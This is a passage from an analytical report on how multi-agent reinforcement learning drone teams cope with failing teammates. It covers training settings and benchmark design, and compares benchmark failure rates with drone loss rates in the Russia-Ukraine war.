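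The teams trained without disturbances, so their scores don't directly measure how far fault training transfers. The study cites EIR-MAPPO as a method that withstands bad actions but not bad observations. However, EIR-MAPPO also did well in its own tests with observation noise, which it had not trained on.

Robustness to one failure probably carries over to another if the new failure leads to situations that training has covered. In the data-collection task of de Souza Lamenza and colleagues, training with varied team sizes covered permanent losses. The policy trained with at most eight drones but also worked with 20, which finished in 15.5 seconds on average, compared with 24.6 seconds for eight. Each drone observes only its seven nearest teammates, so a larger team looks much the same to it.

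A frozen drone would be a different problem for this policy because it would stay in the list of active teammates, and the others might keep leaving the sensors near it uncollected. De Souza Lamenza and colleagues list partial loss of function and intermittent communication among the failures still to be tested.

### Different strengths of the three algorithms

MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO did not differ significantly in overall robustness or resilience. MADDPG handled action noise better, while MAPPO and HAPPO handled observation noise better.

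A convincing explanation for MADDPG's strength is that it explores by adding noise to its actions until training ends, so its agents always practise with slightly erratic teammates. MAPPO and HAPPO also start out acting quite randomly, but their policies become more predictable as they improve. MADDPG's advantage may not extend to a teammate that fails completely, because practising with small random errors is poor preparation for that.

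The researchers credit the central critic for MAPPO's and HAPPO's better results with noisy observations, but MADDPG also has a central critic, so this can't be the whole explanation.

### Early stopping, faster critics and Leaky ReLU

Training settings, or hyperparameters, include the size of the networks and the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the networks. In nine of the 18 tasks, these settings affected performance more than the choice among the three algorithms did.

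Early stopping means keeping a version of the policy from earlier in training instead of the last one. A team's robustness can keep rising and falling after its undisturbed performance levels off. The researchers tested each team at intervals and kept the version with the highest sum of cooperation (undisturbed performance), robustness and resilience. This improved robustness by 13.62% on average, cooperation by 2.85% and resilience by 2.48%.

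This method is almost certain to do well on those measures, because it selects a version using the same scores that the study then reports. Some of the gain is probably luck in the selection tests. Selecting the version with one set of disturbances and testing it with another would give a fairer estimate. A developer using this method would also need to run the disturbances during training.

Giving the critic a higher learning rate than the policy also helped. The policy learns from the critic's estimates, which go out of date whenever the policy changes. A faster critic can correct its estimates before the policy changes much, which makes learning more stable.

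The third helpful setting was Leaky ReLU, a rule for calculating each neuron's output. With ordinary ReLU, a neuron outputs zero for any negative input. If its input is always negative in training, the neuron stops learning, but an unfamiliar observation may later activate it and add an error. Leaky ReLU lets a small part of a negative input through, so the neuron keeps learning.

Generalized Advantage Estimation (GAE) and PopArt, two standard techniques, lowered performance on average. GAE estimates how much better an action was than expected, and PopArt rescales the critic's targets. The researchers suspect that GAE magnifies the critic's errors when rewards are rare or erratic. But in simulated robot bodies with steady rewards, turning GAE off cut the return by about a third on one task and two thirds on another.

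The advice becomes less clear when settings are combined. The researchers picked the best group of settings for each task and used a regression to estimate how well each setting's separate gain carried over into the group. A weight near 1 means that the gain carried over, and a negative weight means that it did not:

| Change from the default | Average effect alone | Weight in combination |
|---|---|---|
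| Critic learning rate ten times higher | Helped | 0.78 |
| Leaky ReLU | Helped | −0.24 |
| GAE turned off | Helped | −0.57 |
| PopArt turned off | Helped | 2.05 |
| One network shared by all agents | Hurt | 0.89 |

A faster critic and no PopArt look useful both ways. Leaky ReLU and turning off GAE do not, even though the study recommends both.

### Shared networks in teams of identical drones

When all agents share one network, each learns from everyone's experience, but learning different roles becomes harder. The researchers add that sharing a policy in effect builds in the assumption that everyone follows it, which makes the team vulnerable when one member doesn't. On average, sharing lowered cooperation, robustness and resilience.

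Results varied widely between tasks, which the average doesn't show. Sharing has a positive weight in the combined analysis because it helped in the traffic tasks, where the agents have similar observations and goals. It also helped in StarCraft, where giving each Marine on `3m` its own network cut MAPPO's return from 18.62 to 11.58. The study therefore recommends sharing for teams of identical agents, such as many drone swarms.

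The study's own quadrotor results complicate this advice. It groups the quadrotor tasks with those where sharing is less effective, because the drones have specialized roles. Even drones of the same model may need to behave differently.

*Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Reinforcement Learning* (Bettini, Shankar and Prorok, 2023) demonstrated this with two identical wheeled robots that had to pass each other in a narrow corridor. One had to pull into a recess to let the other through. With a shared policy, the robots used their positions and speeds to decide who should give way. This worked in simulation, but in real runs, noisy speed measurements made the robots keep swapping roles, and they finished within 60 seconds in only five of ten runs. Robots with separate policies did as well in real runs as in simulation.

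Sharing a network may help a team cope with destroyed teammates, though neither study tested this. If every drone has learned every role, any of them can take over from a lost one, whereas a team in which only one drone has learned to scout ahead loses that skill when the drone is destroyed. The drones in the data-collection task shared a network and handled losses well, but nobody has compared them with drones that had separate networks.

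### How much tuning can achieve

On average, the best settings for each task improved cooperation by 52.60%, robustness by 34.78% and resilience by 60.34%. These percentages appear to be relative to the team's gain from training with the default settings. For example, if an untrained team scores 20 and training with the default settings raises this to 60, a 52.60% improvement means a score of about 81.

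The average gains are probably overstated, since the researchers chose the best settings using the same tests that measured the gains. A percentage can also become very large when the default team has learned almost nothing, so the researchers limited extreme values before averaging. In one task, changing a single setting altered robustness by as much as 1,123%.

The researchers also applied the chosen settings to ERNIE, a method that trains policies to react smoothly to small changes in their input. Cooperation improved by 89.43%, robustness by 65.83% and resilience by 82.96%. This test gives more independent support because they had not picked the settings for ERNIE, though the tasks and disturbances were the same.

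Better teamwork in general may explain much of the increase in robustness, since the tuned teams also did much better without disturbances. The improvement is still useful, but it makes methods harder to compare. A new defence against faulty teammates can appear to work well only because its inventors tuned it carefully and left the ordinary method at its default settings.

### What a fair test has to vary

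A developer checking whether a drone team is robust should run separate tests for faulty sensors, faulty actions, changed surroundings, and lost or delayed messages. The study's 13 disturbances do not include message problems as a separate kind, but *AgentComm-Bench* (2026) measures six communication problems, including delays, lost packets and a collapse in bandwidth.

The teammate tests should include removed, frozen, erratic and adversarial drones, with one drone affected and then several. The severity should rise from an occasional wrong action to complete failure, which a developer could do by raising $\epsilon$ from 0.1 to 1 in steps. Plotting the team's performance at each step would show whether it declines gradually or collapses at some point. To separate the effect of the number of faulty drones from that of the total disturbance, a test with one faulty drone in a team of eight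 should use an $\epsilon$ eight times as high as a test with all eight affected.

Some faults should also end partway through the mission, so the test can measure recovery. Starting every team from the same scattered positions would keep a team's robustness from affecting its resilience score.

Every method in a comparison needs the same tuning effort and several training runs. The developer should choose the settings using one group of faults and keep another group for the final test. For example, a developer who tunes with erratic drones could test with frozen ones. If the same faults are used for both, a high score may only mean that the team suits those faults.

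## Failure rates in benchmarks and loss rates in combat

The right severity for a fault test depends on how often drones fail in use, and the largest source of data on this is the war between Russia and Ukraine. Attack drones there fail far more often than agents in most benchmarks, but reusable drones seem to survive most flights.

A one-way attack drone explodes at its target, so it is lost even when it succeeds. The useful number for these drones is the share that never reach their targets. A reusable drone is meant to return, so its loss rate is the share of sorties (flights) from which it doesn't.

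### Attack drones at the front

First-person-view drones, or FPVs, are small attack drones that a pilot steers using video from the drone's camera. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, reported in *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War* (2025) that 60 to 80% of Ukrainian FPVs failed to reach their targets, depending on the part of the front and the skill of the operators. This figure includes every drone that didn't arrive, whether because of jamming, a technical fault, enemy fire or pilot error.

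A newer miss rate is hard to calculate from the figures Ukraine publishes. According to the news site Euromaidan Press, Ukraine's drone forces used 37,054 FPVs in January 2026 and hit an average of 896 targets a day, or about 27,800 in the month. But reusable bomber drones probably made some of those hits, and several FPVs may have attacked the same vehicle.

### Long-range drones

Russia sends Shahed-type drones hundreds of kilometres into Ukraine, and Ukraine counts how many it stops. The Konrad Adenauer Foundation, a German political foundation, helps publish a monitor of this air war that uses Ukrainian Air Force data. The November figure below comes from *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (Owl Insight, 2026), a monthly tally of both sides' attacks.

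| Month | Share of Russian long-range drones stopped |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | 98% |
| October 2025 | 80% |
| March 2026 | 90% |
| April 2026 | 89% |
| November 2026 | 82% |

The loss rate rises and falls as each side adapts. Ukraine began using interceptor drones on a large scale in the spring of 2026, and Russia responded with faster, jet-powered drones. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) puts the number of jet-powered drones launched at about 350 in June and 1,500 in July, and the share that Ukraine intercepted fell. *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026) reports the Ukrainian General Staff's claim that, in one week of late November, 77% of the jet-powered drones were shot down and 91% of the others were "neutralized". That word can also cover drones thrown off course by jamming.

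These numbers are less exact than they look. Owl Insight's November tally lists at least 159 Russian missiles launched but at least 194 shot down, so the counts can't all be right. The rates also depend on definitions. In November 2025, Black Country Radio's *Russian suicide drone launches quadruple this year* cited data from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, showing that about 64% of Shahed-type drones were destroyed that year, well below most of Ukraine's monthly interception rates.

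Decoys could explain part of such a gap. Anokhin (2026), in *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*, counted 5,131 drones launched that month, 3,065 of them strike drones and the other 40% decoys. If a defender stopped 80% of such a mixture, including every decoy, the loss rate for the strike drones alone would be $(0.8 - 0.4)/0.6$, or 67%.

No comparable rate exists for Ukrainian drones over Russia, because Russia's defence ministry publishes only the number it says it shot down. *В ноябре над Россией сбили 15,8 тыс. дронов* (Kommersant, 2026) adds up the ministry's reports to 15,800 for November and more than 122,000 for the year so far. *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* (Militarnyi) reports an estimate by RUSI researchers, who interviewed Ukrainian officers, that about 10% of strike drones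 reach well-defended targets. That is a loss rate of about 90% for those targets, but Russia can't defend every site, and Ukraine has become better at finding the undefended ones.

### Reusable drones

Neither army seems to publish how many sorties it flies per reconnaissance drone lost. The January figures from Ukraine's drone forces do give a rough limit for bombers taken together with Mavics, the small commercial drones that units mostly use for observation. The forces flew 140,677 sorties and used up 1,119 bombers and 936 Mavics, along with the FPVs and 2,272 interceptors. Each FPV and interceptor used up must have flown at least one sortie, which leaves at most 101,351 for everything else. So the bombers and Mavics flew at most 49 sorties per drone lost, a loss rate of at least 2% per sortie. The true rate could be much higher, because other aircraft flew some of those sorties.

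An average like this also hides large differences between places. In Militarnyi's *The Battle for the “Small Sky”*, a Ukrainian reconnaissance commander near Dobropillia recalls that every flight used to end with the loss of the aircraft. His unit then fitted its Leleka-100 drones with a rear-view camera that warns of approaching interceptors, and no interceptor has brought one down since. This is one commander's account of a product that was about to become standard equipment, but it shows how quickly a loss rate can change.

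Published losses also understate the danger, because pilots stop flying where losses are worst. A Ukrainian commander quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s strike drones now fly with escorts* said that Russian reconnaissance drones now rarely cross the front line because interceptors have shot down so many.

Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s E-300 drone bombers come home full of bullet holes* describes large drone bombers that return damaged and fly again. They count as survivors in a loss table, although a damaged drone may fly slower or steer badly for the rest of its mission.

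### Putting the rates on one scale

A per-step failure probability $p$ looks tiny beside these numbers, but a mission has many steps. If each failure is permanent and the risk is the same at every step, the chance that a given drone fails within $T$ steps is

$$q = 1 - (1-p)^T$$

In the data-collection study, de Souza Lamenza and colleagues call a per-step failure probability of 0.002 frequent, but they don't give the length of a step. At one step per second, only about 6% of drones would fail in a 31-second mission. At ten steps per second, 46% would fail, which is hard to reconcile with the nearly constant completion times.

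The table applies each rate to an imaginary team of eight, assuming that the drones fail independently:

| Source of the rate | Chance that a given drone fails | Average failures in a team of eight | Chance that none fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection, 0.0005 per step | 1.5% | 0.1 | 88% |
| Bombers and Mavics, January 2026 | At least 2% | At least 0.2 | At most 85% |
| Data collection, 0.002 per step | 6% | 0.5 | 61% |
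| StarCraft, crash rate 0.10 | 10% | 0.8 | 43% |
| FPVs, lower estimate | 60% | 4.8 | 0.07% |
| FPVs, higher estimate | 80% | 6.4 | 0.0003% |
| Russian long-range drones, November 2026 | 82% | 6.6 | 0.0001% |
| Ukrainian drones, well-defended targets | 90% | 7.2 | 0.000001% |

The benchmark rates are close to the lower limit for reusable drones and far below the rates for attack drones. To lose 60% of its drones in 31 steps, the data-collection task would need a per-step failure probability of about 0.029, almost 15 times the "frequent" setting. Only the study's five-drone test, which raised $p$ to 1, went that high, and even a lone drone can usually finish within that test's time limit.

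Two tests with the same $q$ can still differ in difficulty, because it matters when the drones fail. If 60% of a team crashes at the start, as in the StarCraft tests, only 40% of its total flying time is left. If the same losses come at a steady risk throughout the mission, the average drone works for

$$\frac{q}{-\ln(1-q)} = \frac{0.6}{0.916} \approx 65\%$$

of the time. The formula also can't turn brief malfunctions, like those used in training MARTA, into loss rates, since those agents soon work again.

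### The DroneSwarm test

One recent experiment covers nearly the whole range of combat loss rates. In *Proxifield*, Tambwekar, Feng and colleagues (2026) simulated 25 drones (five scouts and 20 searchers) looking for people adrift at sea. They raised the probability that a given drone drops out for good during the mission from 0 to 0.8, and got the risk per round by reversing the conversion above. A large language model following written instructions makes each drone's decisions, so the experiment doesn't test a policy learned by multi-agent reinforcement learning.

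Tambwekar and colleagues compared ways of communicating. In their own method, Proxifield, each drone proposes an action every round, and a fixed rule sends the proposal to a teammate with related plans or useful information, who can object before the drone acts. In the star arrangement, one coordinator instructs everyone, and it can drop out as well. A third arrangement gives all the drones a shared notebook. These are the shares of its no-failure reward that each team kept at a failure probability of 0.8:

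| Communication | Reward kept |
|---|---|
| Proxifield | 73.6% |
| Shared notebook | 58.3% |
| None | 39.8% |
| Star | 38.8% |

The star's poor result makes sense, because the coordinator has an 80% chance of failing by the end. The result without communication is odd, because those drones should have kept at least half of their reward. If the risk of failure is constant throughout the mission, a failure probability of 0.8 leaves the team about half of its working time. Drones that never communicate have no coordination to lose, and a smaller team should duplicate less work. Most rescues may come late in the mission, when fewer drones are left, or chance may have played a part, since each condition had only five runs.

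But Proxifield's lead at the highest failure rate is too large to dismiss. Over those five runs, its drones rescued 60 of 100 people, and no other team rescued more than 12. A team can lose most of its members and still do useful work if the rest keep finding one another. No one has tested whether a learned policy would do as well at a failure rate of 0.8.

### Why win rates can't be extrapolated

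The StarCraft results can't be reliably extended to combat loss rates, because two models that fit the same data give very different predictions. With ordinary QMIX on the map with eight Marines, the win rate fell from 94.1% at a crash rate of 0.01 to 71.6% at 0.10. A straight line through these points reaches zero at a crash rate of about 0.39, so it predicts that the team would never win at 0.60. The earlier split into episodes with and without a crash predicts a win rate of 52% at 0.60, because it treats all episodes with a crash alike.

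The tests contain almost no episodes with losses as heavy as those in combat. At a crash rate of 0.10, two thirds of the episodes with a crash have exactly one faulty unit out of eight. At a rate of 0.60, five or more of the eight would be faulty in 59% of episodes. The failures also differ in kind, since a crashed Marine stays on the map and acts at random, while most lost attack drones are gone.

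### Clustered losses

The benchmark simulators mostly make each agent fail independently. The Wolfpack attack is a partial exception because it strikes teammates that come to help, but its strikes are brief. In combat, drones that fly together face the same air defences and jammers, so they tend to be lost together.

Attacks on drone crews are another common cause of losses. *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* (Watling, 2025) describes how Russian forces use drones to find Ukrainian pilots, command posts and jamming positions, then strike them with artillery, glide bombs and FPV drones. One strike on a crew can ground every drone it controls.

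A small example shows how much clustering matters. Suppose a quarter of missions meet weak defences, where each drone has a 15% chance of being lost, and the rest meet strong ones, where the chance is 75%. The average loss rate is still 60%. But the chance that all eight drones survive is now

$$0.25 \times 0.85^8 + 0.75 \times 0.25^8 \approx 6.8\%$$

which is about 100 times the 0.07% for independent losses. The chance of losing all eight also rises, from 1.7% to 7.5%. So a team in combat would meet both extremes more often than the average loss rate suggests, and a policy trained on independent losses would have little practice with either.

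Clustered losses also leave gaps that are larger and more dangerous to fill. If random faults remove four of eight search drones, the survivors are usually still spread over the area. If a jammer removes the four on the eastern side, that whole side is empty, and any survivor that goes to cover it flies into the same jammer. In the data-collection task, a survivor can always take over a lost drone's work safely.

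### Engagement models with attrition

Military modellers have represented this dependence on position for some time. In Walton, Kaminer and colleagues (2026), *Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control*, defending drones protect a valuable target from an attacking swarm, and drones on both sides can destroy one another. The chance that defender $l$ survives a short interval $\Delta t$ is

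$$p_l = \prod_i \left(1 - \lambda\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{d_{li}^2}{\sigma}\right)\Delta t\right)$$

where the product runs over the surviving attackers, $d_{li}$ is the distance to attacker $i$, $\lambda$ is the attackers' rate of fire and $\sigma$ sets their range. The function $\Phi$ is largest at zero distance and falls smoothly as distance grows. The simulator still makes a separate random draw for each drone, but neighbours face the same enemies and therefore tend to die together. Each death also gives the survivors more to deal with.

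Losses also change how the remaining agents move. In this model, attackers steer away from defenders, so a defender can protect the target by driving them off course, but only while it survives. Walton and colleagues tested a planner that tracks the defenders' chances of survival but leaves those chances out of the attackers' motion. It finds solutions in which defenders that are almost certainly dead continue to repel the attackers, which the researchers call "ghost herding".

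The mistake changes how many drones a commander would send. Against 50 attackers, these are the numbers of defenders at which each planner expects the target to be safe:

| How the planner treats a dying defender | Attackers have 10% more range | Defenders have 10% more range |
|---|---|---|
| It repels attackers at full strength forever | 21 | 21 |
| Its effect fades with its chance of survival | About 52 | 37 |
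| Its effect ends when that chance falls to 50% | About 65 | 30 |

The ghost-herding planner gives the same answer whichever side has the better weapons, a clear sign that something is wrong. In a larger engagement, with 200 defenders and 2,066 attackers, the other two planners roughly matched 200 random simulations in which dead drones had no influence. They still differ by up to 13 defenders in the table, so the exact numbers are not very reliable. The defenders also fly precomputed paths and don't react to losses, whereas a learned team could in principle react to them.

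*Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (Clark, Mudrik and colleagues, 2026) includes a simpler case that is closer to the data-collection task. Agents search an area at a constant risk of loss, and a searched patch counts only once its data reaches base. In de Souza Lamenza and colleagues' task, by contrast, drones get credit as soon as they collect from a sensor, even if they are lost immediately afterwards. If drones store data on board, losing one also means losing the data it has collected, unless it has already passed that data to a teammate. Clark and colleagues found that letting nearby agents share data changed how performance scales with swarm size.

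### Sending more drones

Benchmarks fix the number of agents, so a loss always leaves the team weaker than the scenario's designers intended. A commander who expects losses can launch a larger team. At a 60% loss rate, an average of eight drones arrive if the commander launches 20. Launching 27 gives a 90% chance that at least eight arrive, if losses are independent.

Ukraine already plans for drone losses in its deep strikes. Euromaidan Press' *Only 10% of Ukraine's deep strikes hit their targets* (2025) reports that Ukraine has to send 100 to 150 drones, at up to $80,000 each, for ten to get through. At the top price, Ukraine spends $0.8 to 1.2 million for each drone that gets through.

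Extra drones can even lower the loss rate in a search. Suppose eight drones each search one eighth of an area and 60% are lost before they finish. Sixteen drones would each search half as much and spend half as long in danger. Ignoring the flight there and back, their loss rate would be $1 - 0.4^{1/2}$, or 37%, so the share of the area searched by drones that return would rise from 40% to 63%. Clark and colleagues measure this kind of trade-off with a single "effective swarm size", which combines the number of drones with factors such as their speed, range and risk of loss.

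Adding drones helps less when losses cluster. If one jammer covers the only route, 27 drones may do no better than eight. The learned policy must also be able to use a larger team, which the data-collection policy could do but not every policy can.

### What fielded swarms do

Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) argues that large Shahed raids, which news reports often call swarms, are salvos, because the drones generally follow assigned routes and there is no public evidence that they redistribute targets after losses. Some Russian decoys may relay communications, which would be a step towards coordination. The 117 FPVs that Ukraine used against Russian air bases in June 2025 did not act as a swarm either, since planners had arranged the timing and targets beforehand.

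Ukraine's Styx system, made by Swarmer, comes closer. An operator sets the mission and target area, and the drones can divide reconnaissance and strike roles among themselves, adjust their routes and react to losses without a separate command for each decision. Militarnyi describes combat deployments as tactical and mentions groups of three, eight and up to 25 drones. It assessed in August 2026 that neither side had autonomous swarms at scale.

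There seems to be no public evidence that any swarm in combat uses a team policy learned by multi-agent reinforcement learning. Published accounts of Styx describe the drones' behaviour, which hand-written rules or an ordinary task-assignment program could also produce. Developers have good reasons to keep such details secret, so a learned policy may be in use without the public knowing. For now, combat provides no direct test of the training methods described here.

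### Tight coordination or cheap mass

Loss rates this high might seem to rule out closely coordinated teams. If a job needs three particular drones and each has a 60% chance of being lost, all three survive only 6.4% of the time. If a policy gives each drone a fixed role, some roles will usually be empty.

But if any three of eight drones can do the job, enough survive 68% of the time. High losses are therefore a much stronger argument against fixed roles than against coordination. A team would still benefit from working together if its members could all fill every role and regroup as the team shrank.

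The current loss rates of 60 to 90% in the table also come mostly from drones that coordinate little, and coordination might lower them. Russia already pairs some strike drones with escorts that attack Ukrainian interceptors. A learned team that divided such roles better might lose fewer drones, but it could also lose more, for instance if an enemy learned to jam the radio links it uses to coordinate.

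The opposite view is that drones are cheap enough for coordination to matter little. The Australian Army Research Centre reports that Ukrainian companies were making 4.5 million FPV drones a year by 2025. If each drone has its own target, losing half the drones loses about half the effect, and a policy that degrades gracefully is good enough. *Precise Mass in Action*, a RUSI study of Ukraine's one-way attack campaign, concludes that current drones can have a strategic impact on the defender.

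Justin Bronk, also of RUSI, is more sceptical. In Forces News' *Stop the over-reliance on drones to win future battles*, RUSI warns Western armies not to depend on drones, given the problems Ukraine's forces have with them. The ten drones that get through to a hardened factory may do little damage, and a burnt refinery is fairly easy to repair. Large numbers of cheap drones work best against soft, undefended targets.

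In many missions, the chance of success also drops sharply once losses pass a certain point. In the engagement model, the protected target goes from almost certain destruction to almost certain survival over a fairly narrow range of defender numbers. Near such a threshold, losing a few more drones can decide the outcome, and so could a policy that uses the survivors slightly better. A better policy would not change the outcome when the number of defenders is far above or below the threshold.

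Large numbers of cheap drones therefore make more sense than learned coordination for one-way attacks on many separate targets, where drones hardly need one another. Learned coordination is more useful for reusable drones that search, relay messages or guard something together. If about 2% of these drones are lost per sortie, a team of eight loses one roughly every six sorties, and most missions end with the whole team still flying. Benchmark failure rates are realistic for such a team, at least where the enemy is not hunting it.
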